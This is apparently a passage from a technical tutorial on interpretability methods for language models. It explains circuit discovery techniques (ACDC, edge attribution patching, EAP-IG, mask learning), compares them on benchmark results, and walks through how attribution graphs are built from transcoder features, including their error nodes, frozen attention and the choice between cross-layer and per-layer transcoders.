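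Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One was for prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all in the circuit found by hand. On IOI, with 50 prompts and a coarser graph that did not split queries, keys and values, it finished in 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. It kept nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

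The negative name movers were missing from that nine-head circuit. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and recovered these heads, along with several that Wang and colleagues had not described. Some of the extra heads may be mistakes, but the hand-made circuit may also be incomplete, so it is an imperfect benchmark.

The choice of metric matters even more. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges in the hand-made IOI circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence but only 0.59 with the logit difference. A search that tries to keep the logit difference high can easily raise it above the full model's value by removing components that work against the right answer. Some IOI circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, so they do the task differently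 from the model.

ACDC's results can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same information, removing the first has no effect, but the second then becomes essential. ACDC therefore drops whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order of testing change their results on one task.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass is the calculation that normally trains a network. It gives the gradient, which is how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. The score of an edge is then:

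score = (clean activation − corrupt activation) · gradient at the clean activation

If an edge carries the numbers (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupt prompt, and the gradient is (0.5, 3), its score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1. EAP therefore predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1. The second number contributes nothing because it is the same on both prompts, even though the logit difference is very sensitive to it.

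Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by their edge attribution patching (EAP) scores. EAP matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, using a small fraction of the computation. This surprised them, since EAP only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores agreed weakly with the effects of actually patching each edge (an R² of 0.27), and EAP tended to overestimate those effects by about a factor of two.

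EAP goes wrong because it assumes that the metric changes linearly between the clean and corrupt activations. Suppose the metric depends on a single activation x and equals min(x, 1), so it rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the clean value of x is 4 and the corrupt value is 0, patching takes the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at 4 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 4 × 0 = 0, even though the edge accounts for the whole effect. An attention head that already puts nearly all its attention on "Mary" behaves similarly, because changing its query slightly makes almost no difference, while replacing the query would.

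KL divergence fails in a similar way as EAP's metric, although it suits ACDC. On an unpatched clean run, the divergence from the full model is zero, its minimum. The gradients there are all zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient along a path

EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, measures the gradient at several points between the corrupt and clean values and uses the average. In the example above, split the distance from 0 to 4 into four equal steps and take the midpoints:

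| x | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With four steps, the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which happens to equal the true effect. Five steps would give 0.8, and the error shrinks as the number of steps grows.

The usual version blends the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It runs the model on inputs that move in steps from the corrupt prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's, and averages each edge's gradient over those runs. Another version blends activations inside the model instead. With 20 steps, the usual version needs about 20 forward and backward passes for each prompt pair, however many edges there are.

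A circuit can contain nearly all the expected components and still fail when researchers run it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, examines an EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit but reproduced none of the model's performance. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP did much worse than EAP-IG, probably because it missed one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer.

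EAP-IG still scores each edge separately, but the effect of patching two edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Redundant edges are therefore a problem for EAP-IG, as they are for ACDC.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn edge scores into a circuit is to keep the N highest-scoring edges, but some of these may have no effect because they feed a head whose own output is not in the circuit. A more careful procedure starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.

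The researcher also has to choose whether to rank edges by signed score or by the score's absolute value. Signed ranking favours edges that push the model towards the right answer, so it suits someone who wants a circuit that performs the task. Absolute ranking also brings in edges that push the model away from that answer, such as those from the negative name movers, so it is better for explaining everything the model does with the prompt.

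*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a binary search for choosing N, the number of edges to keep in the circuit. Mamba is a language model without attention heads. The researcher sorts the edges and tests a circuit with half of them, then tries a smaller circuit if that one reaches the target score or a larger one if it doesn't. The search takes about 15 tests for 32,000 edges.

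Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges. In the task they tried, this combination did better than EAP alone. If EAP cuts 32,000 edges to 1,000, ACDC needs about 1,000 tests per set of prompts, and each test is an actual intervention on the model. EAP-IG can replace EAP in the first stage.

The last step is to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness on new prompts, with corrupt values everywhere outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues hold back a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data, because a circuit tuned to one list of names may fail on another.

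### Mask learning and other alternatives

Mask learning finds the circuit by training. Each component or edge gets a number m between 0 and 1, and the model passes on a blend:

value passed on = m × clean value + (1 − m) × corrupt value

Training adjusts all the m's together to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards 0. The researcher then rounds each m to 0 or 1. Because the m's change together, this method can account for components that matter only in combination. However, when Conmy and colleagues scrambled a model's weights so that it could no longer do the task, mask learning still produced circuits that partly did it, especially with zero ablation. They took this as a sign that mask learning is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

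One variant, IBCircuit, needs only clean prompts. It trains a mask to preserve performance while limiting how much information gets through. In the CircuitKIT library, this training runs for 1,000 rounds by default. Contextual decomposition, or CD-T, needs neither corrupt prompts nor gradients. It splits each activation into the part that came from a chosen component and the part that came from everything else, then follows both through the later layers. Matrix multiplications keep the parts separate, but nonlinear steps mix them. For example, if the two parts are 3 and −2, ReLU turns their sum into 1, and there's no single correct way to divide that 1 between them. CD-T therefore has to adopt a rule, and Seth and colleagues describe parts of their implementation as approximations.

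RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps EAP's activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes the output score backwards through the network, using a separate rule for each type of layer. RelP aims to match real patching more closely than EAP does, without EAP-IG's repeated runs. CircuitKIT's version is one of the library's less-tested methods, so it is worth comparing a sample of its scores with real patches.

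All of these methods can fail to distinguish what a head does at different positions. The Mamba paper, for instance, sums an edge's scores over every token position before averaging over prompts. An edge that scores +2 at one name and −2 at another totals 0 and is left out of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found a related problem in the Python documentation circuit, where one head does two jobs at two positions but ACDC's graph showed it as a single node. Wang and colleagues had avoided this by treating each head at each position separately, but that works only when all the prompts line up position by position. Haklay and colleagues (2025) extended EAP to score positions separately. To combine prompts of different lengths, they label spans of text by role, such as "subject", and match the spans instead of the position numbers.

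### Which methods perform best

Each new method used to come with its own tests, so results from different papers were hard to compare. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. In the first round, attribution methods and mask learning did best. Later that year, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in a shared task that aimed to beat those results.

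MIB gives two scores, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. CPR is higher when the circuits perform the task more strongly, and it can exceed 1 if they perform it more strongly than the full model. CMD measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The figures below come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives CPR first and CMD second.

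| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Bootstrapped selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

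EAP-IG with blended inputs has a higher CPR than plain EAP on all 11 combinations of model and task that Arad and colleagues report. The two methods are much closer on CMD, and EAP is slightly ahead on three of the 11. The advantage of EAP-IG therefore depends partly on whether the researcher wants a circuit that performs well (CPR) or one that resembles the model (CMD).

The best entries to the shared task built on EAP-IG. The hybrid ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and mask learning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. It had the highest CPR on all three combinations in the table, the only ones its developers entered. Bootstrapped selection recalculates EAP-IG scores on many random samples of the prompts and discards edges that help in some samples and hurt in others. It then fills a fixed share of the circuit with positive edges and the rest with the edges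 whose scores are largest in absolute size. It did very well on CMD overall, but on the colour questions with Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third approach, which scores whole paths from input to output, was strong on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.24 / 0.02) but poor on the same task in Qwen (0.35 / 0.57).

Patching every edge individually, instead of approximating the effects as EAP-IG does, doesn't always produce a better circuit. On IOI, patching had a CPR of 2.30 in GPT-2 small, which was higher than EAP-IG's, but its CPR of 1.21 in Qwen was lower than EAP-IG's. Even exact scores for single edges don't measure how the edges combine.

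These scores also don't measure whether a method has found the right edges. To test that, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known IOI circuit built in. Arad and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended activations was best at separating the true edges from the others, scoring 0.81 out of a perfect 1. EAP-IG with blended inputs scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP's 0.73. These results come from one small artificial model, but the difference is a reason to run both versions of EAP-IG and compare the circuits. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default method.

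### Circuits for a single prompt

The methods described so far average over a set of prompts that call for the same skill. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) tested whether they can also explain a model's answer to a single question, such as a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The methods did badly when applied directly. On MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, or 52% of the model, to recover around 60% of its behaviour. Scores from a single prompt are noisy, but the noise tends to average out over many prompts.

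To fix this, they use a language model to write nine paraphrases of the question, then score the edges separately on the original and each paraphrase to build ten circuits. They test all ten on the original question and keep the best. That circuit recovered as much with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model) as the 200,000 had. Averaging the ten sets of scores did not help, perhaps because it gives less weight to edges that matter only for the original wording.

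Picking the best of ten circuits by score will favour those that score well by chance, so Wu and Barez ran two checks. For one IOI prompt, they compared circuits of 500 edges from the prompt and its variants with one built from 1,000 prompts. All of them shared 66 edges, which suggests a small common core. They also took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, used SAEs to find gender-related features within the best and worst circuits for each, and switched those features off. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

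## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph breaks down a model's next-token prediction on a single prompt into direct effects among tokens, transcoder features, errors and output logits. It needs only one run, because it splits the values computed in that run into contributions from their sources, whereas ACDC and EAP-IG compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) presented the algorithm and applied it to two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

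### The algorithm from prompt to graph

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model continues with "Austin". circuit-tracer builds the graph in eight steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model. Save the activations, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, which are the numbers the model divides by when it rescales a vector.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder, and record which features are active and how strongly.
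3. Subtract each transcoder's output from the true MLP output. Store the difference as an error node, one for every layer and token position.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and denominators from step 1, so that the rest of the calculation treats them as constants.
5. Choose the target logits: the 10 likeliest next tokens, or the smallest set that covers 0.95 of the probability, whichever is fewer.
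6. Run one backward pass from each target logit and each active feature to get all the edges leading into it.
7. Add up each node's influence on the target logits over every route through the graph.
8. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that attribution takes from a few seconds for Qwen-3 0.6B to a minute or two for the 14B model.

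Step 5 can select more tokens than a researcher wants. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the Dallas example, Gemma-2-2B gives "Austin" a probability of 44%, and its five most likely tokens total only 65%. The next five can't raise the total to 95%, so the rule selects all ten, including "not" and "the". The graph then covers all ten tokens, weighted by probability. To find out why "Austin" scores higher than "Texas", a researcher can instead use circuit-tracer to trace the difference between their logits.

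### An exact match and a 50% match

Transcoders can replace a model's MLP layers with or without the error terms from step 3, and the two versions differ greatly in accuracy.

Without the error terms, the model runs on transcoders alone. Each transcoder then reads a residual stream that earlier ones have distorted, so errors build up across layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which had 10 million features. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the top token of the model running on it matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. They had picked harder prompts, on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

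Adding the error terms back gives the local replacement model, which is the model the graph describes. On the chosen prompt, its activations and logits match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders work well. Transcoders that always output zero would also produce an exact match, because the error nodes would hold the entire MLP output. The graph would then contain only tokens, errors and logits, and would explain nothing about the MLP layers.

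The match also holds only for one prompt, because a different prompt has different errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, which is accurate there but can drift from the curve elsewhere. Even when their outputs match perfectly, the two models may use different mechanisms, so researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model.

### Why freezing makes the edges exact

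The edges into a node add up only if each source's contribution does not depend on the other sources. Three parts of a transformer break this rule: the nonlinear function inside each MLP, the softmax that produces attention patterns, and normalisation.

A simplified form of normalisation divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the first input rises to 6, the length rises to about 7.2 and the second output falls to 0.55, even though the 4 hasn't changed. If we keep the divisor at 5, the second output stays at 0.8 whatever happens to the first input.

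Freezing the attention patterns also makes attention linear, because a head with fixed attention weights only multiplies vectors by constants and adds them up. The transcoders replace the MLP's nonlinear function with features that each add a known amount of a fixed direction to the residual stream. Each backward pass stops at these features, so everything between one feature and the next is linear.

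Freezing the model avoids the error that arises in edge attribution patching when the gradient changes with the source's activation. In the frozen model the gradient is constant, so multiplying it by the source's activation gives the source's whole contribution.

The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, which is its value before the transcoder applies ReLU or a similar function. They are exact only for the attention patterns and normalisation denominators of this run. Turning off an early feature in the original model can also change where later heads attend, and the edges don't include that effect.

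### Computing the edges into one feature

The formula for an edge has two parts:

edge from source to target = source activation × virtual weight

The virtual weight is the amount that one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's pre-activation. If only the residual stream connects two features, the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, ignoring normalisation. For example, if these vectors are (0.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.2), the virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the source's activation is 4, the edge from source to target is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

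Features at different positions can affect each other only through attention heads. Each head on a route from a source feature to a target feature multiplies the source's vector by a frozen attention weight and by the matrices that determine what the head copies. The virtual weight is the sum over all such routes, including those that pass through several heads in turn. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so its virtual weight also includes what it writes to each layer before the target.

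circuit-tracer doesn't have to list these routes. It starts a backward pass from the target's encoder vector, which gives the target's sensitivity to every earlier layer and position. It then takes the dot product of that sensitivity with what each source wrote there. A feature writes its decoder vector times its activation, while a token contributes its embedding and an error node contributes the missing part of the MLP output. For a logit, the pass starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. An edge into "Austin" therefore measures how much a node favours "Austin" over the average token.

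As an example, suppose that a "Texas" feature in the Dallas prompt has four inputs and no bias. All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Edge into "Texas" | Share of absolute input |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | +2.0 | 48.8% |
| Token "Dallas" | +0.6 | 14.6% |
| Error node | +0.9 | 22.0% |
| Feature for the TV series *Dallas* | −0.6 | 14.6% |

The pre-activation is 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 2.9. To compare the sources, the algorithm adds up their absolute values, which come to 4.1. The error node supplies 0.9 of that, so the graph leaves 22% of the input to "Texas" unexplained. Without the error, the feature would still have a pre-activation of 2.0.

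### Adding up indirect influence

The token "Dallas" adds only 0.6 to "Texas" directly, but it also activates the "Dallas" feature, which adds another 2.0. Step 7 counts these indirect routes as well. It converts every edge into its share of the target's absolute input, as in the table, multiplies the shares along each route, and adds up the routes. If A is the matrix of shares, the calculation is:

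total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, A covers routes of one edge, A² covers routes of two edges, and so on.

To complete the example, suppose that "Austin" is the only target logit. It gets 80% of its absolute input from "Texas" and 20% from a second error node. Suppose also that the "Dallas" feature and the TV feature get all their input from the token "Dallas". The influences on "Austin" are then:

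| Node | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Token "Dallas" | 0.80 × (0.488 + 0.146 + 0.146) | 0.62 |
| "Dallas" feature | 0.80 × 0.488 | 0.39 |
| Second error node | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First error node | 0.80 × 0.220 | 0.18 |
| TV-series feature | 0.80 × 0.146 | 0.12 |

A node's influence measures its importance but not the direction of its effect, because the calculation ignores signs. The TV feature, for example, scores 0.12 even though it works against "Texas".

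Researchers can also use influence to measure how much of a prediction passes through a chosen group of features. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" should follow. They measured how much of the influence between the inputs and the logits went through features for the upcoming noun. The share was higher when a model correctly output "an" than when it wrongly output "a". It was small in both cases, probably because much of the influence comes from features that raise the logits of both "a" and "an".

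### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logits that traces back to tokens rather than error nodes. In the example it is 0.62, and the two error nodes account for the other 0.38.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. It takes the share that comes from tokens and features, and averages that share over all nodes that have inputs, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. The logit itself has a weight of 1:

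(1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.39 × 1 + 0.12 × 1) ÷ (1 + 0.80 + 0.39 + 0.12) = 0.84

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. The replacement score counts a route only if it goes all the way back to a token, so longer routes lower it. If every node in a graph received 80% of its input from tokens and features, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps back and 41% after four.

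Ameisen and colleagues give an example of this gap for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next token is "telephone". A graph made with a CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph made with per-layer transcoders, which tend to produce longer routes, had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Judged by completeness alone, the two graphs would seem about equally good.

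### What the pruning thresholds do

About a hundred CLT features are active at each token position. A 20-token prompt could have 2,000 active features and around 2 million possible edges between them, too many to read. Pruning first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that reaches a chosen share of the total, normally 80%. It then recalculates influence on the smaller graph and ranks the edges. An edge scores highly if it supplies a large share of the input to an influential node. Ameisen and colleagues keep the top edges that make up 98% of the total score, while Hanna and colleagues' example code for circuit-tracer uses 95%. With Ameisen and colleagues' settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

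The 80% is a share of the nodes' total influence, not of the model's prediction. In the example, the total is 2.31 because the same influence counts at the token, again at the "Dallas" feature and again at "Texas". Those three nodes make up 79% of the total. The second error node takes the set past 80%, so pruning removes the first error node and the TV feature. The pruned graph therefore lacks the only input that worked against "Texas".

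Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation to show what is lost at different pruning thresholds. They count the inputs removed by pruning as errors, so completeness falls as the graph shrinks.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. The next step down removes only 28 more nodes but lowers completeness by another 0.12. It is reasonable to start at 0.80 and raise the threshold if an important feature seems to have no source, since pruning may have removed the source.

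Some evidence supports ranking nodes by influence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured how far the output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and much better than its activation alone.

Building the full graph for a long prompt and then deleting most of it would be wasteful, so Hanna and Ameisen applied circuit-tracer's cap on feature nodes during tracing. The software re-estimates influence as it goes and traces the most influential features first. Until it has traced a feature, it treats that feature like an error node, because it doesn't yet have the feature's inputs.

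### Error nodes stop the trace

An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph has no features to explain where that part came from. In the "Texas" example, the missing 22% might be more information about Dallas or something unrelated, and the graph doesn't show which.

Error nodes made the graph useless in one of Ameisen and colleagues' cases. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The graph included refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, but they weren't connected to anything in the request. This is probably because transcoders are trained on ordinary text and do worse on text that looks very different.

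Larger dictionaries help, with diminishing returns, but switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores the most. Ameisen and colleagues also argue that a graph with many errors can still reveal a real mechanism, and they found several this way. This argument reasonably supports a limited claim, such as that the "Texas" feature contributes to "Austin", but not the claim that no other route matters. Checking the error share of the feature under study also helps, because an important node can be mostly error even when the average score is good.

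The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a model sometimes produces an output because a feature stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about someone well known. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A researcher who already suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph.

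### Frozen attention leaves out why a head attends

Better transcoders can't fix the other main gap, which comes from freezing attention. The graph records what information moved from one position to another, but not why the heads attended to that position. Take this prompt from Ameisen and colleagues:

"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", but these only show that the model copied the name. They don't explain how the model came to attend to that name, which is the interesting part. It probably used an induction circuit, which the graph misses because the algorithm has frozen the queries and keys.

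The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this gap makes the graph essentially useless. The replacement and completeness scores count only errors, so a graph can score well on both and still leave out the main step.

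### Tracing queries and keys

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention patterns. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two vectors:

score = (vector at the query position)ᵀ × W × (vector at the key position)

W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features, plus terms for bias and error. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the terms for one head might look like this, with invented numbers:

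| At the final "Aunt" | "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name | "Sally" as a name of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for an aunt's or uncle's name | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The terms add up to a score of 4.8. Most of it comes from a match between features for aunts' and uncles' names, and some comes from a general tendency to attend to names. Kamath and colleagues found both effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads.

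They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. An ordinary attribution graph can't easily show this, because one edge may combine many routes. If two features are five layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, then at each layer the signal can pass through one of the heads or skip them all, which gives 13⁵ (about 370,000) routes.

To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer, so they could calculate how much each head contributed to it. However, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be accurate only very close to the prompt under study. Two other designs kept transcoders and added replacements or autoencoders for attention, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

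Kamath and colleagues tested their explanations with interventions. On the Aunt Sally prompt, they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" in about 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change that many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. In another test, they gave the model a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). When they turned down the "opposite" features in the queries, the model output synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand".

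For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and did so even more strongly when other features indicated that the model had to choose between options. This explains the step missing from the earlier graph.

These results come from a few prompts on one closed model. Even for those prompts, the method explains only a score, while the attention pattern depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. If the only other position in the Aunt Sally example had a score of 2.0, the softmax would give "Sally" 94% of the attention. If that other score rose to 4.8, the share for "Sally" would fall to 50%, even though every term in the table would be the same. Researchers still have to inspect the other positions by hand to explain why a head didn't attend to them. Many models also use positional encodings that change W with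 the distance between tokens, which complicates the calculation.

### LORSA and complete replacement models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameters aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. OpenMOSS provides the open alternative: complete replacement models that use transcoders for the MLP layers and a second kind of sparse network, low-rank sparse attention (LORSA), for attention.

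A LORSA layer learns to predict an attention layer's output using many small heads. Each head writes in only one direction, as a transcoder feature does, and only a few heads are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that shrinking the part that determines where each head attends reduced performance significantly, especially once this part was smaller than in the original heads. LORSA therefore keeps it at full size and shares it among groups of heads. A group closely resembles one original attention head split into separate outputs. The heads in a group often have related but distinct functions, though some groups have no clear theme.

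Neuronpedia's Qwen3-1.7B graphs that include LORSA heads show transcoder features as circles and LORSA heads as triangles. Selecting a triangle opens a panel that lists the individual features and the query-key feature pairs that contributed most to the head's attention. Lin and colleagues used the Dallas prompt as their example.

Their announcement gives no figures for how much the new nodes improve the replacement score, or how often they reveal a step that ordinary graphs miss. The errors that Kamath and colleagues ran into are a reason for caution. LORSA also replaces the outputs of attention layers, and whatever it fails to reproduce becomes another error. Before relying on one of these graphs, it makes sense to compare its error share with that of an ordinary graph for the same prompt.

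*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to split queries and keys directly into a small number of interpretable components, without building a graph. For models without LORSA, researchers can answer part of the question with path patching. They can use it to find which earlier heads set the queries of any head that seems to carry an important edge, as was done for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

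## Choosing transcoder features, neurons or sparse models as the units

Before tracing begins, the researcher chooses which kinds of node an attribution graph can contain. Transcoder features are the usual choice, but a researcher can also trace a prediction through SAE features or the model's own neurons. OpenAI has instead trained small models with so few connections that people can follow them directly. The choice affects how many nodes a graph needs, how much of it ends in error nodes, and how closely its steps match the model's own.

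### What SAEs, PLTs and CLTs reconstruct

An SAE reconstructs an activation from that same activation. On the residual stream, its features cover everything that earlier components wrote there, including the output of attention heads, which transcoders leave out. Edges between SAE features on either side of an MLP are difficult because the MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of a feature before it on a feature after it depends on what else is active. Transcoders avoid this problem because they replace the MLP.

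Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) both predict MLP outputs, but they differ in which features can contribute. For the MLP in layer 3:

PLT: predicted output = D₃ z₃ + c₃

CLT: predicted output = D₁,₃ z₁ + D₂,₃ z₂ + D₃,₃ z₃ + c₃

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the feature activations that the encoders compute from the inputs to MLPs 1, 2 and 3. D₁,₃ is the decoder matrix through which layer-1 features write to layer 3, and c₃ is a constant vector.

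Draye and colleagues explain that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make graphs shorter because similar features often appear in several layers. If the MLPs in five successive layers all strengthen the idea of "Texas", per-layer transcoders (PLTs) may need five "Texas" features with up to 10 edges among them. A CLT can use one feature that writes to all five layers.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes more memory than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) because it has more decoder matrices. For a model with L layers, a CLT needs L(L + 1)/2 of them and PLTs need L. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so a CLT needs 136 matrices and PLTs need 16. For a model with 32 layers, a CLT would need 528 and PLTs 32. A researcher can also train PLTs a few layers at a time, but has to train all the layers of a CLT together.

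Writing to later layers also lets a CLT skip steps the model carries out. Suppose that one MLP detects "Dallas", the next turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and a third turns "Texas" into "Austin". If these always occur together in the training text, a CLT could reproduce all three outputs with one "Dallas" feature. Its reconstruction would be perfect, and its sparsity penalty would be lower than with three active features. But the graph would have an edge straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and no error node would reveal the missing step. PLTs are less prone to this because each layer's features have to work from that layer's own input. A surprisingly direct edge in a CLT graph is worth checking by disturbing the MLP layers in between to see whether the model needs them.

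### How much better CLTs are than PLTs

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared ways of training transcoders. Most of their tests used GPT-2 small, with 100 million tokens of training text. They measured each design's replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to tokens rather than error nodes, on 260 prompts.

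To make the comparison fair, they gave the designs roughly the same number of parameters. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so the number of encoder and decoder vectors is:

PLTs: (12 + 12) × 131,072 ≈ 3.1 million

CLT: (12 + 78) × 32,768 ≈ 2.9 million

The CLTs generally had better replacement scores than the PLTs even with a quarter as many features per layer, at least when no more than a few hundred features were active on each token. Lindsey and colleagues describe the PLTs as worse, but not dramatically so, and CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. A researcher who lacks the resources for a CLT can therefore still do useful work with PLTs, although the gap on a single prompt can be wide, as it was for the "Examiner interviews" graphs.

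They also don't know why cross-layer connections help, or what these correspond to in the original model. One hypothesis is that part of each MLP behaves linearly, and that the cross-layer connections carry features through that part. If so, skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path to a PLT, should do nearly as well as CLTs. On GPT-2, they reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than plain PLTs, but their replacement scores were no better. The linear path may have passed on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip-transcoders did better than PLTs overall, but not as well as CLTs. Google DeepMind's advice to use skip-transcoders for attribution graphs is therefore reasonable for Gemma 3, but someone training transcoders for another model should test both.

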